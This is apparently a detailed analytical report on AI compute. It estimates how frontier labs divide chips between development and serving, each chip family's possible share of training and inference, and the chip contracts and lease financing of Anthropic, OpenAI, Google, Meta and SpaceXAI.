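A hypothetical lab has one model with 200 billion active parameters. The lab trains it on 50 trillion tokens, then has it write 20 trillion tokens of practice answers and learn from them. For a year, the finished model processes 3 trillion tokens a day for users, or 1,095 trillion in all.

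| Work | FLOP | Assumed utilisation | H100e-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 50 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 28 million |
| Writing practice answers | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 5% | 22 million |
| Learning from those answers | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 11 million |
| Serving users for a year | 43.8 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 615 million |

Generating the practice answers takes 9% of the arithmetic in the final run but 36% of its chip-hours, because the chips generate them slowly. A lab that moves from ordinary training to reinforcement learning can therefore need many more chips for about the same number of operations.

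The final run takes about 62 million H100e-hours. If that is 10% of development, close to Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, development takes about 620 million hours in total. Serving takes 615 million, so the lab splits its compute almost evenly between the two and needs around 140,000 H100e running all year. Counting only the final run as development would wrongly put serving's share at 91%, because it leaves out all the experiments.

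That result is only as good as the assumptions, as the next table shows by changing one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Development's share of chip-hours |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Serving reaches 20% utilisation instead of 10% | 67% |
| Serving reaches only 5% utilisation | 33% |
| The final run is 22.6% of development, as at MiniMax | 31% |
| The model has 100 billion active parameters | 50% |
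| Users mostly get a second model half the size | 67% |

If a lab trains and serves the same model, the model's size appears in both formulas and cancels out, so it doesn't matter that most leading labs keep it secret. But labs usually sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their best one, and an outsider who doesn't know the mix can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Tokens also differ in how much chip time they take. A model can read all the tokens of a question at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units much busier than writing the answer does. Operators can store the results of processing text that a model has already read, so a coding agent that returns to the same files may add millions of tokens to the count but very little work. A single utilisation figure for all tokens does not reflect these differences.

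The right utilisation figure also changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each H100e could therefore handle nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, and an estimate that used last year's utilisation would overstate serving compute by the same factor.

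### Which method to trust

If a lab publishes its accounts, they are the better starting point because they cover everything the lab paid for, including failed experiments that no outsider could count. However, they depend on how the company classifies its costs. The token method avoids that problem, but it requires the number of tokens, the mix of models and the utilisation. It also requires the ratio of final training runs to development, which has to come from an analysis of accounts.

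The methods would be most useful together. If Anthropic published how many tokens it processed, an outsider could check whether the chips needed to process them would cost close to $3 billion in six months. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the prospectus gives no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token. They want the American financial regulator to require these figures, just as it already requires oil producers to report how many barrels they produce and the cost per barrel.

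### Why a share of spending isn't a share of compute

The share of a lab's spending that goes to serving can be much higher or lower than the share of its compute used for serving, partly because chips differ in price. According to the SemiAnalysis figures discussed earlier, Anthropic rents TPUs for about $0.69 per H100e-hour, while a lab renting GB200s might pay $1.13. If a lab did all its development on the TPUs and all its serving on an equally powerful set of GB200s, serving would be half of its compute but 62% of its spending.

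Contract length can have a similar effect. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The premium isn't public. If short-term compute cost 1.5 times as much, it made up about 41% of the compute Anthropic bought, or 34% if it cost twice as much.

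The premium also affects estimates of how fast Anthropic's compute grew. Its spending rose 77% from the second quarter to the third. If it bought no short-term compute in the second quarter and its long-term prices didn't change, its compute grew 47% at the lower premium and 32% at the higher one. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the TechCrunch journalists who found the figures linked the higher costs to deals with smaller cloud providers and thought the effect was probably temporary.

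A share of chip-hours can also differ from a share of arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs, or jobs fail and need debugging. Suppose the experiments in the invented lab above run at 15% of peak speed. Development then uses half of the chip-hours but does 61% of the arithmetic, because serving runs at only 10% of peak speed. The final run accounts for 10% of development's chip-hours and 13% of its arithmetic.

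The share of spending is the right measure for questions about money, such as whether a lab can pay its bills. Chip-hours are better for judging how many chips the lab could move from serving customers to research.

### How growth changes the division

As OpenAI gained customers, serving's share of its compute rose from about a quarter to about half in one year. At Anthropic, that share seems to have fallen from 40% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, even though revenue was 14 times as high as in the first half of 2025.

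The fall is possible because each dollar Anthropic spent on serving compute brought in at least $5.50 in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.70 in 2025. More efficient chips and software, or a shift towards customers who pay more per token, could explain part of the change. But the 2025 figure comes from press reports and the 2026 figure from the prospectus, and the size of the jump is a reason to suspect that they are based on different definitions of serving costs.

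Anthropic signs most of its compute contracts too far ahead for its supply to follow its revenue closely. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew 144% and compute spending only 64%. In the third, revenue grew 47% and compute spending 77%. If serving customers had cost a constant 15% of revenue, it would have taken 21% of compute spending in the first quarter, 31% in the second and 26% in the third. The share in a single quarter can therefore depend more on when new data centres opened than on a lab's priorities.

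The third-quarter share could also be much higher than 26%. If Anthropic bought all of its short-term compute to keep up with customers, serving took at least 51% of its spending. The number of tokens also probably grew faster than revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%.

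Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. Suppose a lab starts with 30% of its compute in serving, and over a year its compute grows fourfold and each H100e comes to handle 1.8 times as many tokens. Meeting a tenfold rise in demand would then take about 42% of its compute, or 56% if its compute only tripled. To protect its research, the lab would have to raise prices or turn customers away.

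### Busy and quiet hours

The division also changes over the day, because people use AI more during working hours. A lab needs enough serving chips for the busiest period, so some are idle at night.

A hypothetical lab with 1 million H100e needs 600,000 of them to serve users for 12 busy hours a day and 300,000 for the 12 hours overnight, or 45% of its capacity on average. If researchers can use the spare chips every night, development gets the remaining 55%. If they can't, development gets only the 40% that serving never needs, and 15% of capacity sits idle. The lab would probably count the idle chips as serving, since it bought them for that purpose, so its accounts would show 60% for serving when users needed only 45%.

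Some development work is easier than the rest to run during hours when customer demand is low. Generating practice answers for reinforcement learning, producing synthetic data and running evaluations all use the same kind of software as serving. A lab can also split this work into small jobs and stop them when users return. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, so a lab is unlikely to start and stop one every day.

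Labs may also be unable to switch some of their serving chips to development. Epoch AI cautions that a developer may lack operational control over the chips a cloud company uses to host its models. For instance, Anthropic's researchers can't necessarily use the chips that serve Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft when customer demand is low.

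## Dividing each chip family's share between training and inference

Outsiders can estimate which chips Anthropic uses and roughly how it divides its spending between developing Claude and serving it, but these estimates don't show which chips do which work. They could be the same whether Trainium handled most of the research or most of the serving. Any claim about a chip family's share of training or inference has this limitation unless its source has seen how the labs assign their chips.

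### What two totals can establish

Totals like these still limit the possible answers. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Trainium2 made up 52% of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025. A megawatt supported about 754 H100e of Trainium2 or 977 H100e of Anthropic's other chips, so Trainium2's share of computing power was a little lower:

0.52 × 754 ÷ (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) = 46%

Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e, of which 0.54 million would then have been Trainium2. Suppose two-thirds of this compute, or 0.79 million H100e, went to development, and the other 0.40 million served customers. If Anthropic did all its serving on Trainium2, 0.14 million H100e of Trainium2 would be left for development, or 18% of development compute. If it did no serving on Trainium2, all 0.54 million would go to development, or 68% of development compute.

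For a chip family with a share *c* of a lab's compute, and a kind of work that takes a share *w*, the family's share of that work lies between these limits, which statisticians call Fréchet bounds:

lowest = max(0, *c* + *w* − 1) ÷ *w*

highest = min(*c*, *w*) ÷ *w*

Trainium2's share of Anthropic's serving could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because either Trainium2 or Anthropic's other chips could have done all of it.

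Even the range of 18% to 68% is more precise than the evidence supports. The chip mix is for the end of 2025, while the two-thirds figure comes from spending in the first half of 2026, and a share of spending isn't quite the same as a share of compute. The next table also includes results using the 60% that press reports imply for 2025, and both ends of Epoch AI's range for Trainium2.

| Trainium2's share of power | Share of H100e | Share of development compute, if development takes two-thirds | If development takes 60% |
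|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 29% | 0–44% | 0–49% |
| 52% | 46% | 18–68% | 9–76% |
| 70% | 64% | 46–96% | 40–100% |

The bounds are much tighter for a lab that uses mostly one kind of chip. If Nvidia GPUs made up 95% of a lab's compute and half of the compute went to development, Nvidia's share of development would be at least 90%. OpenAI was close to this position in 2025.

The same formula can be applied worldwide, using each family's share of the installed stock at the end of 2025. Nobody knows how much of the world's compute is used for inference, so the table shows results for two assumed values.

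| Chip family | Share of all compute | Possible share of inference, if inference takes half | If inference takes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66% | 32–100% | 51–94% |
| TPU | 18% | 0–36% | 0–26% |
| Amazon | 6% | 0–12% | 0–9% |

### Evidence about who uses which chips

Knowing where even a small part of the work runs can narrow the range. Cloud companies' platforms accounted for about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, all of it used for serving. Amazon says that Trainium runs most of the inference on its platform, Bedrock. If half of the 10% ran on Trainium2 and the other half on GPUs and TPUs, at least 5% of Anthropic's compute would be Trainium2 that did no development, and at least another 5% would be other chips that did none. Trainium2's share of development would then be between 26% and 61%, instead of between 18% and 68%. The even split is made up for this example, but Amazon,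 Google and Microsoft could supply the real one.

Labs' public statements are of limited help in estimating this split. Anthropic (2026) writes that it trains and runs Claude on all three chip families, and calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner". The first statement implies that every family does some development and some serving, but it would be true even if the amounts were tiny. The second suggests that a good deal of development happens on Trainium, but doesn't give an amount.

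Developers sometimes name the chips that trained a particular model, but they usually mean the final training run, which was only about a tenth of OpenAI's development spending in 2024. If the same was true of Anthropic, learning that a Claude model's final run used only Trainium2 would show that Trainium2 did at least 10% of development, but the bounds already put its share at 18% or more. Learning that the run used only TPUs would cap Trainium2's share at 90%, which wouldn't narrow the bounds either.

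A lab could settle the matter by publishing chip-hours by family and purpose. None of the five has done so.

### Chips designed for one kind of work

An analyst could seemingly divide Google's and Amazon's chips between training and inference by counting those marketed for each purpose. Google sold the v5e as its cheaper TPU and the v5p as its larger one for training. Its eighth generation made the division explicit, with the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Amazon had Trainium for training and Inferentia for inference.

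This would have given the wrong answer for the v5e. Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models lists the v5e among the chips used to train them. Google later trained the smallest of its open-weight Gemma 2 models on 512 v5e chips and the largest on 6,144 v5p chips. Google seems to have chosen chips based on the size of the job as well as its type.

Dividing chips by name would also misclassify Trainium, since Amazon uses it heavily for inference. Epoch AI's published total for Amazon combines Trainium and Inferentia, so it can't be split by name.

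The TPU 8t and 8i are better evidence, because Google designed them as a pair, one for training and one for inference. Google also gets them through different partners, Broadcom and MediaTek, whose accounts may eventually show how many of each it ordered. But the orders would only show how Google planned to use the chips. The two differ by only 20–25% in peak speed and memory bandwidth, so if users were waiting, running inference on spare 8t chips would be much better for Google than leaving them idle.

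A lab can also use an inference chip only for development, to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. A million 8i chips might therefore serve the public or help train the next Gemini.

Labeling chips as training or inference chips also becomes less reliable as they age. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, and thinks many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in service. Nvidia and Google release new generations faster than that. A lab will usually want its newest chips for its largest training runs, while older clusters can handle the many small jobs of serving, so chips bought for training tend to end up serving customers. This is an economic argument, and labs publish little data that could test it.

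At least one data centre appears to have switched, at least partly, from training to inference. SpaceX rented Anthropic one of its data centres near Memphis, where xAI had trained its Grok models. Anthropic announced the deal together with higher usage limits for Claude, which suggests that at least some of the chips went to inference. A database that labelled the site "training" when it opened would probably now be wrong.

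### Why peak speed is the wrong weight

Even if we knew which chips were doing inference, adding them up in H100e would misstate each family's share, because inference depends on memory as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how much this matters. It estimates how many tokens the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million GPUs, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

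The estimate splits each request into reading the prompt (prefill), which is limited by arithmetic, and writing the answer (decode), which is limited by moving data to and from memory. Operators can overlap these stages by using arithmetic units that are idle during one user's decode to start on another user's prompt. The total time is then the time needed for all the arithmetic or for all the data movement, whichever is longer.

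For a GB200 rack serving *B* users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the theoretical time in milliseconds is:

time = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*)

Memory bandwidth limits speed below about 870 users, and arithmetic limits it above that. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover drops to 130 users.

Real systems fall short of this. Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that the GPUs reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, partly because the bandwidth figure includes time spent moving data between GPUs. Correcting for this cut a rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Prompt length affected the world total far more.

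| Prompt and answer length (tokens) | Output tokens per second from the same chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

Token counts alone can misrepresent how many chips each workload uses. If half of these chips answered short requests and the other half worked on the longest ones, the first half would produce 98% of the output tokens, even though the two halves were identical. Counting prompt tokens as well would lower its share to 74%.

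Comparing chip families' shares of inference capacity fairly requires knowing how many chips of each model run inference and how many tokens per second each chip produces on the same workload. Multiplying these two numbers for each model and adding the results gives a family's inference capacity. Dividing that by the total for all families gives its share.

The TPU v7 and Nvidia's B200 have almost the same peak speed, but in the tests by Ibarra and colleagues described earlier, their relative output depends on how fast each user receives tokens. With equal numbers of each chip, the TPU's share would be about 51% if every user received 20 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, the costs in those tests imply that a v7 produces about 14% fewer tokens than a B200, so its share would drop to 46%. It would probably drop further against Nvidia's large racks or with 4-bit numbers.

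### Benchmarks that could supply the weights

Tests with a single question and answer poorly represent coding agents, which may return to the same files hundreds of times. SemiAnalysis points out that such long sessions can fill a chip's memory with stored context. The operator then has to move some of that context to slower memory and back, and doing this well depends on software. Short tests mostly measure the chip and its low-level code.

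Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark closer to this kind of work. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find the largest number of agents a system can run at once while meeting speed targets. The results are given per chip, per megawatt and per dollar of hourly rent, and the per-chip figure is the one to multiply by a chip count. However, total throughput includes prompt tokens that the system has already processed and stored, which take very little computation.

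Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* cautions that any such test covers only one model, at one scale, on one platform, and that a chip scoring below its theoretical limit may just need more software work. Google has an interest in that argument, since its software for outside customers is younger than Nvidia's, but it is right that a measured weight can be out of date within months.

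When no benchmark covers a chip, memory bandwidth is the best substitute. Epoch AI tracks total bandwidth shipped by multiplying the number of chips shipped each quarter by their bandwidth. By this measure, Trainium2's share of Anthropic's fleet rises from 46% to about 52%, if the other chips have the same ratio of bandwidth to peak speed as an H100. The method fails for designs that keep the model in on-chip memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq's chip, which has no high-bandwidth memory but can move 150 terabytes per second.

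### How fast inference capacity is growing

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a weight of this kind for the whole market, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

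The difference must come largely from the newer chips. If the stock starts at 1 unit on both measures, a year later it has gained 1.6 units of peak compute and 3.6 units of inference capacity. Each H100e added during the year could therefore do about 2.25 times as much inference as one in the older stock. This assumes that both growth rates describe the full stock and that the old chips performed as before.

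That is plausible for Nvidia's chips. In the tests Nvidia cites, a million tokens cost 4.5 times as much on an H100 as on a B200. A B200 costs more per hour, so it must have produced more than 4.5 times as many tokens per hour, or at least twice as many per H100e. Better software accounted for some of the difference.

Chip families with newer fleets therefore have a larger share of inference capacity than of peak compute. Suppose one family has a million H100e, all more than a year old, and another has a million that all arrived in the past year. Each has half of the H100e, but if both fleets match the averages above, the newer one has 69% of the inference capacity.

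In May, Epoch AI estimated less dramatic growth in inference capacity, at 3.4-fold a year, the same as its figure for growth in computing power at the time. But it assumed that every GPU was in a 72-GPU rack, so its estimate excluded any gain from replacing older, smaller servers with those racks. The November index accounts for links between chips and is probably the better guide for agents.

Both figures describe how much inference the chips could do if their owners used them for nothing else, so neither figure would change if a lab moved half its chips to research.

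### How to judge a published share

Published shares of "the inference market" seldom come with all this information. For example, one could easily use figures in Epoch AI's May article to claim that TPUs have 24% of the inference market. Google, which runs mostly on TPUs, was processing about 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the research group Exponential View's estimate for all providers comes to about 5 billion. The following checks work for this claim and for most others.

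1. Find out whose inference is in the total. Google's tokens leave out whatever Anthropic runs on rented TPUs, and may include some that Google ran on Nvidia GPUs. A count of customers' tokens also leaves out the practice answers that labs generate for training.

2. Identify the unit. Here it is tokens, very likely including prompts. If Google's prompts were eight times as long as its answers, it was writing only about 130 million tokens per second.

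3. Ask how much work each unit represents. Many of Google's tokens belong to short search summaries. If its average model needed half as much computing per token as everyone else's, its share of the work would be 14% instead of 24%.

4. Check how the author decided which chips do inference. Measured use is good evidence, and a chip's name is weak evidence. The claim about TPUs rests on the general remark by Google's finance chief, mentioned earlier, about the company's internal use.

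5. Compare the result with the bounds, using figures from the same date and in the same unit. TPUs had 18% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If half of all compute did inference, their share of it in H100e could have been anything up to 36%, so 14% and 24% are both possible. A claim of 50% would need either a much smaller total for inference or evidence that TPUs produce far more tokens per H100e than other chips.

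## Which chips each frontier lab uses and has contracted for

Anthropic uses all three chip families. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI run mostly on Nvidia GPUs, and Google DeepMind mainly uses TPUs. The labs have ordered a wider mix of chips than they run today, and some of the chips on order won't arrive for years. Some compute commitments (contracts to buy or rent future capacity) oblige a lab to pay in full, while others let it cancel most of the deal, so the headline value is a poor guide to what the lab owes.

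### Anthropic

Trainium2 probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025, with TPUs and Nvidia GPUs making up the rest. In 2026, Anthropic added Nvidia GPUs that it rents at Colossus, SpaceX's data centres near Memphis. It also uses some AMD GPUs, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

The table lists the largest contracts in Anthropic's prospectus. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the SpaceX terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the Broadcom figure from *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

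| Supplier | Chips | Value | Period | Anthropic's right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPU systems | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Unknown |
| Google Cloud | TPUs and possibly others | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Probably mostly Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
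| Microsoft | Probably mostly Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Google and others | TPUs | Possibly $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery and deployment |

The Google Cloud minimum was $114.5 billion in the October prospectus, and Anthropic raised it a week later.

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the chips. If it spent only $100 billion with Google Cloud by July 2033, it would owe the remaining $21.3 billion of the minimum, subject to some adjustments. The suppliers also have to deliver the capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to provide.

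These minimums are in dollars, so they don't determine how many of each kind of chip Anthropic will use. Parekh links roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments to TPUs, but that includes the possible purchases from 2028 and everything Anthropic will spend at Google Cloud, which also rents out Nvidia GPUs. The firm commitment to TPUs is between $161 billion, if only the Broadcom leases count, and $283 billion, if all the Google Cloud spending counts.

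In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had ordered multiple gigawatts of TPUs, to arrive from 2027. The Broadcom leases are large enough to cover that order. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for roughly the first gigawatt, and at that price, with interest, the leases' $161.2 billion would pay for about 4 GW. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of chips of all types at the end of 2025.

### Anthropic's rental from SpaceX

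In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, further agreements had raised the maximum total to $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

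That would be $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Over a year it would be about $37 billion, while by Sean's calculation the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums together average about $34 billion. So Nvidia GPUs may well be Anthropic's largest compute expense in early 2027, although TPUs make up more of its long-term commitments.

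Anthropic can get out of its contract with SpaceX much sooner than the others. The agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards. SpaceX can also cancel, so Anthropic can't be sure of keeping the chips until 2029.

The price of the May agreement seems high. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the agreement gave Anthropic about 0.3 million H100e. At $1.25 billion a month, that is about $5.70 per H100e-hour, five times what a lab might pay to rent GB200s. But Anthropic may be getting more chips than that. Epoch AI assumes a single data centre, while Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX describes the agreements as covering capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II.

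### Why Anthropic's reported total keeps changing

Reports in October and November 2026 put Anthropic's total commitments at between $542 billion and $900.9 billion. The October prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves, and they didn't all count the same ones.

Forlini adds $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 to the possible $125–150 billion of TPUs, for a total of $542–567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Parekh puts the total close to $800 billion. Rijo reported that Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion on 2 November. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes,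 2026).

| Reported total | What it appears to include | Possible TPUs from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts | Included |
| Up to $750 billion | $475 billion of cloud contracts and $125 billion of chip leases | Included |
| Nearly $800 billion | $475 billion of cloud contracts and $161 billion of Broadcom leases | Included |
| $895.4 billion | All signed purchase commitments and leases, 2 November | Left out |
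| $900.9 billion | The same, 10 November | Left out |

The second and third rows are a reconstruction, but the sums fit well. Adding $475 billion, $125.2 billion and $150 billion gives $750.2 billion, and replacing the $125.2 billion with $161.2 billion gives $786.2 billion. The $125.2 billion is five years of rent, without interest, for Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan to lease computing equipment and data centres itself instead of going through a cloud company. Interest might explain the gap between $125.2 billion and $161.2 billion, but the rate would have to be about 10% a year. Lenders charge less than that on Anthropic's first TPU lease, so the two figures may cover different sets of leases.

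The lowest total, $417 billion, is the hardest to interpret. Forlini describes it as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but Anthropic signed its Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts between March and October 2026. Either the date is wrong or the figure excludes those contracts.

Anthropic's own figure of $900.9 billion is the best measure of what it has signed. It is also the highest total, even though it excludes the possible TPU purchases, which would bring it to $1.03–1.05 trillion. The five firm contracts in the first table come to $558 billion, and Kahn's figures imply about $85 billion more for other cloud companies, including Nscale and Lambda. Long leases on data centres probably account for much of the remaining sum of nearly $260 billion, since some commitments run until 2045.

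If this total counts the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, Anthropic could avoid paying roughly $90 billion of that by cancelling early. Anthropic owes only $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. It owes half the total, $451.6 billion, by the end of 2030 and the rest after that.

### OpenAI

OpenAI ran almost entirely on Nvidia GPUs at the end of 2025. According to Parekh, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

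Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 GW, with an opportunity to expand to about 16 GW, and values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion. That figure appears to cover all 16 GW, because it works out at $37.5 billion per gigawatt for 16 GW and $50 billion for 12 GW, and the first is closer to the industry average of about $26 billion for servers and networks. At $37.5 billion per gigawatt, the 12 GW would cost $450 billion, which includes plans as well as signed contracts. The $600 billion is therefore an estimate of what Nvidia could sell to OpenAI, rather than an amount OpenAI owes.

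OpenAI's earlier agreement with Nvidia is a good reason to distinguish plans from contracts. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed them. By early 2026 the investment had become a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

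Part of the expansion depends on a new campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has agreed to take about 8 GW. Only the first 0.8 GW should be running by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). To reach 16 GW by the end of 2030, OpenAI and its partners would have to complete most of the campus in about three years.

OpenAI has also ordered chips from at least four other companies. Under the deals as announced, AMD would supply 6 GW of GPUs, Broadcom 10 GW of a chip that OpenAI helped design, Amazon about 2 GW of Trainium, and the chip start-up Cerebras 0.75 GW. If all of these orders and the Nvidia plans went ahead, Nvidia's share of the new capacity would be only 39–46%. But these are multi-year targets, and OpenAI still uses far more Nvidia chips than any other kind.

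The Broadcom chip, Jalapeno, was due to enter use by the end of 2026. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip team, previously worked on Google's TPUs (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out*, 2026).

TPUs are the latest addition to OpenAI's plans. OpenAI began renting some through Google Cloud in 2025, but then said it had no current plans to use them. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported that OpenAI now intended to buy them. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the final terms were not yet known, and OpenAI and Google declined to comment. OpenAI has started preparing by advertising for an engineer to lead adapting its best models to TPUs, for both training and inference.

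### Google DeepMind and the sale of TPUs

Google DeepMind doesn't have to sign contracts like these, because Google provides its chips. Nearly all of those chips are probably TPUs, since Google prefers them for its own work. Google has also arranged to rent Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, but it hasn't said whether DeepMind will use any of them.

DeepMind's supply therefore depends on how many TPUs Google orders and how many of them it sells or rents to others. Google spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what it spent a year earlier. It is also finding more outlets for TPUs. Oracle will offer both the 8t and the 8i in its cloud from 2027. According to Parekh, Oracle is buying the chips, and they will go to large customers it shares with Google.

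Oracle's cloud infrastructure president, Mahesh Thiagarajan, explained the move by saying that different AI workloads need different kinds of computing (财联社, *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU*, 2026). Oracle is one of OpenAI's main cloud suppliers, so OpenAI could end up using some of these TPUs. Neither Google nor Oracle has named the customers.

### Meta

Meta's lab mainly uses Nvidia GPUs. In February 2026, Meta and Nvidia announced a multi-year agreement for millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The same month, AMD announced that it would supply Meta with up to 6 GW of GPUs. Meta also has its own chip, MTIA, but the chip is less directly useful to the lab because Meta first developed it for recommender systems.

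The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had also agreed to rent TPUs from Google for several billion dollars, and Parekh lists Meta among the buyers. Several billion dollars would be a small part of the as much as $145 billion that Meta expects to spend in 2026. The announcements don't show how Meta will divide the chips between its frontier lab and its recommender systems.

### SpaceXAI

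Nvidia GPUs are the only AI chips SpaceXAI is known to use. SpaceX said in May 2026 that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II.

SpaceX has since promised a large part of its fleet to competitors. If Anthropic pays the same price per chip as in May, its $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 0.74 million H100e. Google rents another 0.28 million. That would leave SpaceXAI, SpaceX's own lab, with less than 0.4 million of the 1.4 million H100e that SpaceX had in Memphis in mid-2026. If Anthropic pays less per chip, it is getting more of them. SpaceX is probably installing new chips to make up for this, so SpaceXAI's supply may not have fallen that far.

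### Leases financed by outside lenders

Outside lenders are financing Anthropic's first TPU systems, according to Epoch AI. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never have much more at risk than the value of the equipment delivered.

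The lenders' main worry is that Anthropic might stop paying. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU system it supplies, has promised to cover part of their losses. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold, and would then cover any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Its maximum exposure is reportedly $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
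|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The guarantee saves Anthropic money because lower interest allows a lower rent. Without it, A2 might have had the same interest rate as B, which would have added $660 million a year in interest on $24 billion. That is the most the guarantee could be worth on A2, because B's rate is higher partly to compensate its lenders for being repaid last.

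Google provides similar support for the buildings. The cloud company Fluidstack is leasing five data centres for Anthropic, with a combined 1.43 GW of IT power. The developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them, and Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, lenders still charge 7.75% interest. Google's guarantee there starts only when the lease does, so it doesn't protect lenders if construction runs late. In return, Google received the right to acquire shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf.

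Nvidia is doing much the same for OpenAI in Ohio, on a larger scale. It will cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments to the campus's developer, SB Energy, under certain conditions, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Bloomberg described this guarantee as an agreement to spend up to $105 billion on the campus. The guarantee applies to the first 4.25 GW, and Nvidia has an option on the other 3.75 GW. The only cash Nvidia has said it will put in now is a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy (NVIDIA, 2026).

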